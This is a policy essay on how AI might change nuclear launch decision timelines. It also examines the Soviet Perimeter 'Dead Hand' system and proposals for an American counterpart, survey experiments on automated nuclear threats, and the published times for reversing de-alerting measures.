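The defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing the US Space Force's software for rejecting false tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile. Agahi also describes proposals to compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and to look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Such checks could be valuable, but a program that monitored only the sensors would have missed the faulty chip of June 1980.

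Combining different kinds of data is at an earlier stage. Peck (2026) reported in September, in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, that the Pentagon wanted AI to "cut through the confusion of missile defense". Agahi adds that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, hopes to find connections that human analysts might miss. Using such a tool for nuclear warning would be a further step.

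The data are also changing, because the military is adding many smaller tracking satellites that have not gone through nuclear certification, the formal process for showing that a system does exactly what its designers intended. Hays thinks a report from the certified warning satellites might be enough to wake the president. He asks how much weight officers should give to lower-quality data from the new satellites, and how anyone could certify an AI that combines both kinds of data.

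Cotton described the largest saving of time. He said he would much rather return with options in "a couple of minutes" than "a couple of hours" if a president asked for a plan (quoted in Trevithick, 2025, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*). Developers already have similar ambitions for conventional war. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such tool.

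The hours of planning that Cotton describes fall outside Blair's timetable, though. A president responding to a warning chooses from options prepared long before, so faster planning adds nothing to the seven minutes. In a slower crisis, faster planning might even remove a useful delay, because a president can have second thoughts during the two hours that the staff need.

Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and ICBMs, suggested in March 2025 that AI should choose the route for a launch order. He said an operator could not tell which of many signal paths an enemy had compromised. Hays rates such rerouting as a medium risk because it could accidentally cut out key decision-makers and in effect hand their authority to someone else.

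Although defending the networks that link a president to the nuclear forces saves no time when they are working normally, it may matter more than speeding up any single step, because a president who loses contact with the forces cannot use the time that remains. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing programs that defend critical networks by themselves.

### Who gets the saved minutes

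In Blair's timetable, the first warheads land at minute 27 and everything except the decision takes 20 minutes, which leaves the president seven minutes to decide. Software could plausibly speed up the assessment, the briefing, and the drafting and sending of the order, which together take six minutes. Halving that time would give the president ten minutes to decide, and eliminating it, which no real system could do, would give 13.

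The other 14 minutes are spent detecting the launch, reaching the president, proving identity, preparing the missiles and firing them in sequence. AI could shorten these steps less. Even if it eliminated the rest of the timeline, which is impossible, the remaining 14 minutes would be too long to save the silo missiles from a submarine-launched missile that arrives in 12.

Faster software can give the president more time to question advisers, but not more time to consider the radar evidence. Suppose it cuts the assessment from three minutes to one and a half, and the briefing from a minute to 30 seconds. The president then starts deliberating at minute 8 instead of minute 10 and still has until minute 17, which makes nine minutes instead of seven. But the ground radars still can't detect the missiles until they come into view, between minutes 10 and 15.

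Saving two minutes after the decision would be more useful. If officers could authenticate and send the order in one minute instead of three, the president could wait until minute 19 to decide. If the radar report came as late as minute 15, the president would then have four minutes to weigh it instead of two.

Suppose the software saves the same two minutes before the decision, but commanders plan around the faster system. They worry that some warheads will arrive early, so they schedule the last missile to leave at minute 25. The president must then decide by minute 15. The decision period starts at minute 8, so it still lasts seven minutes, and the radar report might arrive just as it ends.

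| Case | President starts | Deadline | Decision time | Time left after the radar report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair's timetable | Minute 10 | Minute 17 | 7 minutes | 2–7 minutes |
| Two minutes saved before the decision | Minute 8 | Minute 17 | 9 minutes | 2–7 minutes |
| Two minutes saved after the decision | Minute 10 | Minute 19 | 9 minutes | 4–9 minutes |
| Two minutes saved before, but launch moved forward | Minute 8 | Minute 15 | 7 minutes | 0–5 minutes |

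The last case is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that commanders would behave this way. It is plausible because, by Blair's account, commanders have long preferred to launch before the first warhead lands. Expectations could have the same effect without any change to the written procedure, since advisers used to getting an answer in seconds may see a president who waits for the radar as indecisive. Williams worries that AI could shorten timelines so much that people have to rely on it to keep up.

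Missile defence could get officers used to making decisions quickly with AI. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior American officers want AI to play a key part in commanding Golden Dome, a planned missile shield. Speed makes sense for a shield because an interceptor launched late is useless and a mistaken interception does relatively little harm. Whether officers would carry that speed over into nuclear decisions is a guess.

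Better software might help most by rejecting false alarms before anyone calls the president. NORAD took eight minutes to dismiss the alarm of November 1979, and by minute 8 in Blair's timetable officers are already trying to reach the president. A program that correctly rejected the alarm in two minutes would have made that call unnecessary. But the program would also have to be accurate, and Hays warns that fast automated systems could bypass the sensors that should corroborate the first report.

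### How the time could shrink

In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk to the Pugwash movement of scientists, Lin (2025) separates the risks of a state's own AI from those of an adversary's. A government can refuse to buy a bad warning program, but it cannot choose what technology a rival uses. An adversary could use AI to interfere with the state's command networks, feed its leaders false information or make its forces easier to destroy.

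New missiles can shorten the time available for a decision even without AI. Hays expects 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an intercontinental attack, but only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. Ordinary ICBM warheads also travel at hypersonic speed, but a hypersonic glide vehicle flies lower, so ground radars detect it later. It can also turn, which keeps its target uncertain for longer.

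In 2021 China tested a weapon that travels part of the way round the Earth in orbit before it descends. Such a weapon could reach the United States from the south, where the Americans have shut down warning radars in Texas and Georgia. The tests and closures are documented, but their effect on a president's decision time is an inference. The main loss would probably be radar confirmation, since satellites should still detect the launch. If a weapon did arrive five minutes earlier than Blair assumes, the president would lose more time than the three minutes that software saves by halving the staff work.

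Faster decision-making by rivals is a vaguer threat. The Pentagon is building a network, known as CJADC2, to link sensors and weapons across all its forces, mainly for conventional war. Hays says the goal is to act faster than an adversary can decide. A rival with such a network could prepare an attack sooner, leaving less time for diplomacy beforehand, though its missiles would be no faster. The slower side might then put its own forces on higher alert.

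The evidence for this comes mostly from officials' statements. Neuman said that if the military failed to consider AI, "we're going to lose". *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress can affect the risks countries take when they bring AI into the nuclear domain. A state that overrates its rival's system might therefore deploy its own before it is ready. Hays also speculates that the two sides' AI systems could react to each other in unintended loops.

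Attacks on warning systems are easier to document. Hays describes Chinese and Russian tests of increasingly capable anti-satellite weapons, and quotes former STRATCOM commander John Hyten calling the large American warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". Without those satellites, the Americans would first detect an ICBM attack by radar, at minute 10 at the earliest. Assessing the warning, reaching the president and giving the briefing would take another nine minutes, so the president would be ready to decide at minute 19, two minutes after the deadline.

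An attack like that might occur outside a nuclear war. Lin imagines an AI with the authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the same satellites also served nuclear forces, their owner might think a nuclear strike was coming. No state is known to have given an AI that authority, but some satellites do serve both purposes. Hays notes that American satellites certified for nuclear communications mostly carry conventional traffic.

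AI could change the time available for a launch decision most by finding hidden weapons. Leaders face no deadline for launching missiles from submarines on patrol because an enemy cannot find the submarines. Lin argues that AI combined with advanced sensors might locate them, which could tempt an adversary to strike first. Leaders would then see a risk of losing submarine missiles, as well as silo missiles, if they waited.

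Lin presents locating every American submarine at sea as a possibility, but it would be very hard. If an adversary had a 90% chance of locating each of eight submarines, independently of the others, it would have only a 43% chance of locating all eight, and a single survivor would carry about 90 warheads. Assuming independence may understate the danger, though, because one breakthrough in sensing might expose all the submarines at once.

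Automation has probably made missiles on trucks easier to find. The Pentagon's Project Maven has used AI since 2017 to find objects in surveillance data, and American forces used AI to identify targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Tracking every mobile launcher in Russia or China at the same moment is much harder. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence.

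Fear that technology can find hidden nuclear forces could shorten the time available for a launch decision even before the technology works. A government that suspects its hidden forces can be found might rely more on launching on warning, and its rival could not easily prove the suspicion wrong.

### Which uses are worth the risk

People who debate these uses mostly agree that a computer shouldn't decide on a launch. Shanahan (2025), a retired general, would leave launch decisions entirely to human leaders in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) thinks the risks of a smaller human role probably outweigh the benefits, but wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how conflicts escalate.

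For the support jobs, Lin considers a use of AI safer if mistakes would do little harm, businesses have tried something similar, and people have time to review the output and known facts to check it against. It also helps if the rest of the system can work without the AI and someone can limit the damage when it fails. Predicting when a part will wear out meets most of these conditions. Missile warning does badly on them because mistakes could be catastrophic, there is little time for review, and nobody has data from a real nuclear attack.

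Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would "almost certainly" have taken the alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic exercise reproduces everything the sensors would detect. That seems too strong, since where engineers connect the AI may matter as much as how capable it is. The actual satellites and radars detected nothing that night, so an AI connected directly to them would have had good evidence of a false alarm, but one that received its data further down the line, mixed with the simulation, would have mistaken the exercise for an attack.

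Neuman acknowledged that operators cannot judge the output if the data are corrupt. He proposed keeping a human in the loop, but someone who sees only the output, like the officers in the imaginary warning centre, could not spot the corruption either.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Scharre and Depp ask whether the military should require two independent AI systems, with different algorithms and different training data. Hays suggests three, with one in daily use and the other two isolated until the alert level rises. Disagreement between the systems would warn officers that something was wrong, but resolving it could use up the minutes that AI had saved. The systems could also make the same mistake, since all of them would have to learn about nuclear attacks from simulations.

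Scharre and Depp's article also shows how much the wording of a label can matter. If a program detects that a missile is taking on fuel, its display could read "fueling" or "preparing to launch". "Fueling" describes what the program has detected and might prompt an analyst to look for more evidence, whereas "preparing to launch" is a conclusion about intentions and could be wrong.

Some real cases support the warnings about new errors, although none comes from nuclear command. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, stresses that people were directly supervising the chatbot that produced the false report about a Chinese ship. To illustrate the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence, Agahi cites the American-Israeli war against Iran, particularly the strike on a school in Minab on 28 February 2026, which killed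 more than 150 people. Neither case shows how often a warning program would fail, but in both, people had longer to check than they would during a missile alert.

The optimists' best argument may be that AI could let a president wait until after an attack to decide. Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI could make retaliatory forces more resilient. Hays thinks it could help commanders work out which forces and communication links had survived an attack. A president who trusted those forces and links to survive would not have to decide by minute 17. So far this is a hope, but it could free far more time than the few minutes available from quicker assessments and briefings.

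### Fail-safe reviews

Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out a fail-safe review that takes account of AI. These comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews check that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams thinks reviewers may no longer be able to assume, as they could in the past, that systems mostly behave as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement remains central. She adds that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand AI.

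Reviewers could settle some of the arguments about time by running the same simulated attacks and false alarms with and without the software. They could record when the president's stand-in hears of the warning, when the radar report arrives and when the option to launch expires. This would show whether the president gets the minutes the software saves. They could also count how many false warnings reach the stand-in, since an increase would outweigh the benefit of a faster system.

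AI for nuclear command would need repeated review because developers keep changing their models. Hays proposes a national authority to certify these systems and test them again after any material change to a model or its operating conditions. Its staff would include independent civilian experts and specialists from the military and intelligence agencies.

States could do all this without a treaty on AI in nuclear command, which Lin considers practically unverifiable. A domestic review avoids that problem, but it covers only one side's systems. American reviewers might confirm that a new program gives the president two more minutes without knowing that a rival's new weapon will soon take away five.

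## Automated retaliation and the argument for it

A state that fears losing its leaders in those few minutes can arrange to retaliate without them. The Soviet Union did so with Perimeter, a backup command system it devised in the 1970s and tested in 1984. Westerners often call it the Dead Hand. Some people think such a system makes accidental war less likely, because a leader who is sure the country can retaliate doesn't need to launch on warning.

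### How Perimeter was meant to work

Perimeter stayed dormant until the leadership activated it. According to Podvig, leaders did this through the same preliminary command that opened the channels for a launch order. The command also allowed a reserve command post to issue the launch order itself, but only if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were both lost. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) mentions radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for detecting the explosions.

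An attack that killed the leaders would probably have cut the ordinary communication lines too, so command rockets would have carried the launch order. They would have flown over the missile fields for about half an hour, radioing the order and unlock codes directly to the missiles, which could then fire without their local crews.

In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) reconstructed the test of 13 November 1984 from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details. The General Staff sent the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow region. The station passed a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, and the rocket relayed it in flight to an SS-18, a large ICBM, in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence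 had tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, but saw nothing remarkable in them.

### Whether a person stayed in the loop

Published accounts disagree about what happened inside the bunker. In one of the starkest, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin describe a launch that follows from lost contact alone. Both are American deterrence specialists who want a US counterpart to Perimeter.

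| Account | Conditions for launch, once leaders activate the system | What people in the bunker do |
|---|---|---|
| Blair | Lost contact with the General Staff, nuclear explosions nearby | A small team carries out mechanical steps |
| Podvig | Confirmed explosions, loss of the leadership and the central command post | Someone assesses the situation, with unknown freedom to refuse |
| Schwartz and Horowitz | A nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, lost contact with the leaders | An official receives the authority to launch |
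| Lowther and McGiffin | Lost contact with the leaders | No role mentioned |

The best evidence against a fully automatic Perimeter is a 1985 document that the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) made public. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". Leaders would activate it in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Belyakov would hardly have complained if Perimeter were already such a system. Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the Soviet command system never operated this way.

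The crew's role is still uncertain. The crew was a real safeguard if an officer could weigh the evidence and refuse to launch, but if it only carried out mechanical steps, its role was closer to the formal approvals described earlier. The leaders who activated Perimeter made a human decision, but they approved a launch in advance and left someone or something else to judge whether the conditions for it had been met.

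Perimeter's present state is also unclear. In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin cited an interview in which Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, described the system as improved and functioning. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it "may still be active in some form". Podvig thinks Russia's procedures may have changed in some respects but the basic operations probably remain the same.

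### Why assured retaliation might make leaders more patient

Lowther and McGiffin suggest that Perimeter gave Soviet leaders the confidence to ride out a first strike, because retaliation would follow even if they died. A leader without that confidence must either fire immediately or risk never being able to fire.

Suppose a leader thinks that failing to retaliate after a real attack would be as bad as starting a war by mistake. Firing at once then looks better than waiting if:

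odds that the attack is real > 1 ÷ chance that waiting destroys the ability to retaliate

With a 50% chance of losing the ability to retaliate, the leader fires at any odds above 2 to 1. With a 1% chance, the odds have to exceed 100 to 1. In the earlier example, a satellite warning during a crisis put the odds of a real attack at 10 to 1. That would be enough for the leader with the fragile system to fire, while the leader with assured retaliation would wait. If the warning was false, no warheads would land and the crisis would pass. (Most leaders presumably dread starting a nuclear war by mistake more than failing to retaliate. That raises both thresholds but leaves one 50 times the other.)

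Soviet planning fits this logic. Podvig cites a document suggesting that the military expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, and that those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Planners who considered that enough were under little pressure to launch their missiles before an attack destroyed them.

But Perimeter contributed little to the Soviet Union's willingness to wait before retaliating. Years before the 1984 test, the Soviet Union had considered launching on warning and chosen to ride out an attack instead. It also hardened its silos and built backup command posts, and its radars could not detect missiles early enough to make launch on warning attractive.

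An automated retaliation system can reduce the danger from a false warning even if the enemy doesn't know it exists. It can reassure its owner that retaliation will follow a real attack, so the owner can wait before responding to a warning. A secret system does fail to deter the enemy, which is why the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) jokes that a secret doomsday machine is useless.

### When the trigger is false

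Assured retaliation protects against a hasty launch on a false warning, but automating it creates the risk of an accidental launch. Blair thought it was impossible to know how likely Perimeter was to launch by accident, but that the risk clearly rose in a nuclear crisis, when leaders would be most likely to activate it.

Requiring several conditions at once is less safe than it sounds, because a single event could meet them all. One warhead could hit Moscow through an accident or an unauthorised launch, killing the leaders, destroying the central command post and setting off the sensors. Podvig says Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. In this case they would be dead, and only the crew could choose not to retaliate.

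Suppose, for illustration, that a convincing false warning occurs in 100 of 10,000 crises, and that a leader with fragile forces fires on half of these warnings. That leads to 50 mistaken wars. If an automated system assures retaliation, the leader fires on only one in ten, which leads to ten. The system prevents 40 wars, so it does more harm than good if it launches by mistake in more than 40 of the 10,000 crises. If a crew stops nine out of ten false triggers, the system can have up to 400 of them before it does more harm than good.

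Keeping the crew makes retaliation only slightly less certain. If there is a 5% chance that they refuse to launch after a real attack, the leader's chance of losing the ability to retaliate rises from 1% to about 6%, and the odds needed for firing at once fall from 100 to 1 to about 17 to 1. The leader would still wait after the satellite warning. The case for assured retaliation therefore mostly supports having command posts, links and weapons that survive an attack (survivable forces can remove the time pressure in the same way), and gives much weaker support for removing the last person.

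### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) began with the shrinking time for a decision in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, and missiles had since cut that to half an hour or less. They quoted an engineer at RAND, a research institute, who said a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch.

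They considered three other ways out and found drawbacks in each:

- The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, for instance by putting ICBMs on roads and railways. It would have to accept that many Americans would die before it responded, and to rework a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.
- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, which they called "antithetical to American values".
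- It could put missiles close to its adversaries to shorten their decision time too, in the hope of forcing them to negotiate.

Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces. They acknowledged that AI was "no panacea" and said that, whichever remedy the country chose, their main concern was the shrinking time to decide.

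In the 2024 article's more detailed version, a new president would go through possible attacks with advisers after the election and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and remind the president of the relevant response chosen earlier. In automatic mode, the system would match the incoming attack to the closest scenario and would itself authorise the chosen response. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary about the switch. Several algorithms of different designs would have to produce the same result for each assessment, and people would step in if the results differed.

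*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described the original proposal as giving AI "control over the launch button". Lowther and McGiffin reply that their design avoids giving AI the authority to decide. The president would already have chosen the response, but in automatic mode the software would decide whether an attack was happening, and a mistake in that decision would be a false warning.

They also say an American Dead Hand would "serve a similar purpose" to Perimeter. But Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, while the American system in automatic mode could respond to "inbound weapons", launching on warning with no president to doubt the warning. The argument that assured retaliation makes leaders patient doesn't support automatic launch on warning. Using several algorithms wouldn't help if they all received the same false data.

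In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputes that the new Russian weapons change much. He points out that the Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ICBM, so leaders would have more time. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens coastal cities and ports but cannot reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but one that has existed for decades.

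The six-minute missile is harder to dismiss. At five times the speed of sound, the figure Lowther and McGiffin give, it would cover roughly 550 kilometres in that time. It could reach Washington from the Atlantic but not the silos in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming. As with a submarine missile aimed at the capital, the danger would be losing the president, not the missiles. Retaliation could therefore wait for a successor, since firing within seconds wouldn't save anyone in Washington.

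O'Brien's other objection is that the data could be unreliable, because an adversary has strong reason to feed false information to American sensors before a war and to attack satellites and communication links once it starts. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that became a Go champion, but O'Brien replies that a Go player can always see where the pieces are. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that making AI resistant to manipulated inputs has historically been very hard. O'Brien admits that people can be fooled too, but he sees no sign that a computer would do better.

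He would rather use AI to help analysts, and protect the leadership with simpler measures such as mobile command posts and a presidential plane that can refuel in the air. Submarine commanders could also carry letters of last resort, sealed instructions like those British prime ministers write in case an attack destroys the government. A letter does much of what Perimeter does, but leaves a person to judge whether the country has really been attacked.

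Lowther and McGiffin make a stronger point when they complain that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises. A president could rehearse for false alarms as well as attacks without an automatic mode.

### Threats that nobody can call off

Automation might also appeal to a state that wants to frighten others into giving way. Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying one out invites devastating retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer could similarly make a threat more believable, because the prospect of retaliation would not stop the computer from launching unless someone had programmed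 it to take retaliation into account.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments, published in the journal *International Organization* in January 2026. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version people kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO action.

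Each member of the public saw one of these two versions, while the 117 members of parliament saw both, in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change (about 39% either way) |
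| Willingness to back down | Higher | No significant change | Support for defying Russia about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

In the first experiment, 20% of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the human-controlled one. The automated threat in that experiment stated explicitly that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Later experiments omitted this statement because a real system might allow an override.

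The MPs' answers only partly fit the theory. If automation works by making a threat more believable, the MPs should have found the automated threat more believable, but they did not. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates, because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have found it easier to justify to voters why they backed down.

Making the threat explicit increased the MPs' willingness to back down more than automating it did. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that all participants first read a vaguer warning that did not threaten nuclear use. Compared with that warning, an explicit threat under human control raised the MPs' willingness to back down by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automating the threat added another 0.18 points.

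### The temptation to break a human-decision rule

A promise that a person will always decide whether to launch leaves that person free to change their mind. This reassures people worried about accidents, but it is inconvenient for a government that wants its threats to look irrevocable. Such a government could refuse to accept a human-decision rule, or accept one and drop it in a crisis. The first experiment suggests that doing so might provoke little extra reaction. Automating the threat did not significantly increase participants' sense of threat from Russia or their support for military spending, perhaps because both were already high.

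Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, expect states to be most tempted to automate a launch if they fear losing their leaders in a surprise attack or are losing a conventional war. They still think most leaders are unlikely to do so, because it would be dangerous and leaders dislike giving up control.

A government could also falsely claim to have an automated system while its leader kept the decision to launch, since outsiders could hardly check. The bluff would avoid the risk of a malfunction, but it would undermine the state's own pledge of human control and might encourage a rival to build a real automated system.

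Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding multilateral ban on automated launch that each country would also write into its own law. They admit that checking compliance might be impossible, but think a formal commitment would mean more serious consequences for breaking it. States could also threaten sanctions against anyone they caught building such a system.

The survey can't show how well an automated threat would work in a real crisis. Nine percentage points is about ten of the 117 MPs, most of whom would not take part in a government's decision. They answered a questionnaire about one imaginary invasion, with no allies to consult and no chance to negotiate. Seeing both versions may also have drawn their attention to the difference between them.

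Participants were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and, in the automated version, that the system was on, whereas a real prime minister would have to work out whether Putin was bluffing. The researchers measured how likely people thought an accident was, not how likely it would be. The imaginary system would fire a nuclear weapon on detecting conventional missiles or aircraft, so a radar error could set it off before NATO had done anything.

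## De-alerting measures and how long each takes to reverse

A state that worries about a hasty launch can slow down its weapons without changing its decision procedures. It might rewrite a war plan, turn a key in a silo or drive a warhead to a depot, which can delay a launch by anything from minutes to months or even years. That delay may not give a leader longer to think.

Some published delays are the time needed to return a single missile to alert, and others are the time for a whole force. A force that needs a month to return to full alert may have its first missile ready within hours.

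### Targets and war plans

The lightest measure, aiming missiles at the open ocean in peacetime, has been in place since Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on it in 1994. Kristensen and McKinzie note in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (2012) that crews can reload the real targets within minutes. They quote STRATCOM, which accepted the change as "an easy-to-reverse action with significant political potential".

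In *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, Blair proposes a change to war plans that would be harder to undo. The military would drop the options for prompt launch and massive attack, and would remove the targets in a way that takes substantial work to reverse. He estimates that it would take many hours to retarget the missiles and many days to restore the old procedures. The change would require no physical work on the missiles, but a president who received a warning would have no prepared option for launching immediately.

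### Switches, cables and silo doors

Every Minuteman silo has a safety switch to protect maintenance workers. A worker turns a key and pulls out a locking pin, which breaks the circuit that would ignite the missile's first stage. The launch crew, several miles away, can still monitor the missile but cannot fire it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015) recommends leaving all the missiles in this state, which it calls "safing".

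Reversing this measure requires a team to visit every silo. STRATCOM said in 1994 that changing the alert status of its 580 missiles would take about four days. In 1991, maintenance crews safed 450 missiles in no more than two days, and Blair thinks crews could return 450 to alert in about half a day.

Stronger measures disable the missile itself. Karas (2001) examined several of them for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*. Cutting a missile's power or disabling its guidance system would delay a launch by hours or at most days. Removing the guidance set might delay it about as long as removing the warhead.

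A state could also disable the machinery that opens a silo's door, or pile rocks on the door so that a bulldozer has to clear them. Karas treats a delay of hours for each silo as the minimum worth having. The physicist Richard Garwin suggests in *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* that 20 metres of earth on top of each silo would enforce "some hours of delay". His estimate probably assumes several bulldozers at each silo. A cone of earth 20 metres high, with sides sloping at 35 degrees, holds about 17,000 cubic metres. If a large bulldozer shifts 500 cubic metres an hour, one would need 34 hours to clear the cone, and four would need about nine.

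Russia can launch its truck-mounted missiles from inside their garages, through sliding roofs. Blocking the roofs or disabling the launchers could add hours to the time needed to launch. Karas would want crews to be able to reverse the change in the field, so that the trucks could still drive off and hide.

### Submarines and aircraft

American submarines on their way to patrol areas are already on "modified alert", a lower state of readiness, and the navy could keep them in that state. Karas thinks they could return to full alert in hours rather than days. Global Zero, in its alternative to the Trump administration's 2018 posture review, puts the delay at 24 to 72 hours. The estimates may differ because Karas was describing existing practice, whereas Global Zero was setting a goal that the navy would have to design procedures to meet.

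Blair would also send submarines to sea without their inverters, electronic devices that crews install on the missile tubes before a patrol. He estimates that re-alerting most of the American force would take about 24 hours if the silo switches were open as well.

Keeping submarines out of range of their targets can also delay a launch. A submarine that patrols a day's sailing outside missile range cannot fire at its targets for at least a day. This is harder to arrange when the navy puts fewer warheads on each missile, because a missile with a lighter load can fly further.

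In 1998 Britain declared that its submarine on patrol would be at a "notice to fire" measured in days, rather than the minutes that were standard during the Cold War. NATO also lengthened the readiness time of the fighter-bombers that would drop American bombs in Europe, from minutes to weeks in 1995 and to months in 2002. Kristensen and McKinzie report that aircrews now have 30, 180 or 365 days to prepare, depending on their unit's assignment.

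### Taking off the warheads

Removing a missile's warheads is the hardest measure to reverse. Karas estimates that putting them back would take hours to days for a single ICBM and weeks to months for tens or hundreds. Blair estimates days to weeks if the warheads are stored in neighbouring silos or submarine tubes, and weeks to months if they are in depots on land.

Blair had earlier been much more pessimistic about the American ICBMs. In a passage that Karas quotes, he warned that reloading the whole force in an emergency "would take years to complete" without a substantial investment in equipment, because the air force had too few transport vehicles, warhead bays, installation tools and trained crews. When reporters asked about the warheads that the 2001 posture review would take off missiles and keep in reserve, the Pentagon official J. D. Crouch said that restoring them would take weeks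 at the very least, "but likely months and even years".

Blair's later estimate of "weeks and months" may be shorter than his earlier "years" partly because there are fewer warheads to load. American ICBMs carried about 2,000 warheads when Karas was writing in 1998, and they now carry 400. Blair's later estimate also covers most of the arsenal, including bombs for aircraft, which are much easier to load.

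| Measure | Published delay | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles aimed at open ocean | Minutes | Each missile | Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012 |
| Prompt options removed from war plans | Many hours to retarget, many days to restore procedures | Whole force | Blair, 2008 |
| Safety switches opened in silos | Half a day, two days or four days | Whole US ICBM force | Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015, citing Blair, the 1991 experience and STRATCOM |
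| Safety switches opened and submarine inverters withheld | About 24 hours | Most of the US force | Blair, 2008 |
| Power or guidance disabled | Hours to days | Not specified | Karas, 1998 |
| Silo doors blocked | Hours | One silo | Karas, 1998 |
| Silos buried under 20 metres of earth | Some hours | Not specified | *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* |
| Russian mobile launchers disabled | Hours | One launcher | Karas, 1998 |
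| Submarines on modified alert | Hours | Submarines at sea | Karas, 1998 |
| Submarines on modified alert | 24–72 hours | Submarine force | Global Zero, 2018 |
| Submarines kept out of range | One day or more | One submarine | Karas, 1998 |
| British submarine at longer notice to fire | Days | One submarine | Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012 |
| Bombers unloaded | Within 24 hours, or a few days | US bomber force | Strategic Air Command, 1991; Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012 |
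| NATO fighter-bombers at low readiness | 30 days to a year | Aircraft units | Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012 |
| Warheads in neighbouring silos or tubes | Days to weeks | Most of a 500-warhead force | Blair, 2008 |
| Warheads removed from ICBMs | Hours to days | One missile | Karas, 1998 |
| Warheads removed from ICBMs | Weeks to months | Tens to hundreds of missiles | Karas, 1998 |
| Warheads removed, no new loading equipment | Years | Whole US ICBM force | Blair, quoted by Karas |
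| Warheads in depots on land | Weeks to months | Most of the arsenal | Blair, 2008 |

The table gives the date of each estimate, and all of them predate the forces of 2026. Karas finished his main draft in 1998, and Sandia published it in 2001. Blair and the Union of Concerned Scientists counted 450 Minuteman missiles, and there are now 400. No government seems to have published newer figures. The times for a switch or a door should still be accurate, because the Minuteman III and its silos are still in service. The times for reloading warheads are the least reliable, because they depend on how many vehicles and trained crews the air force has today.

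### What sets the pace

Most of these delays come from people travelling between silos. For a force that several teams restore at once:

time to re-alert = preparation + (silos per team × work at each silo) + travel between silos

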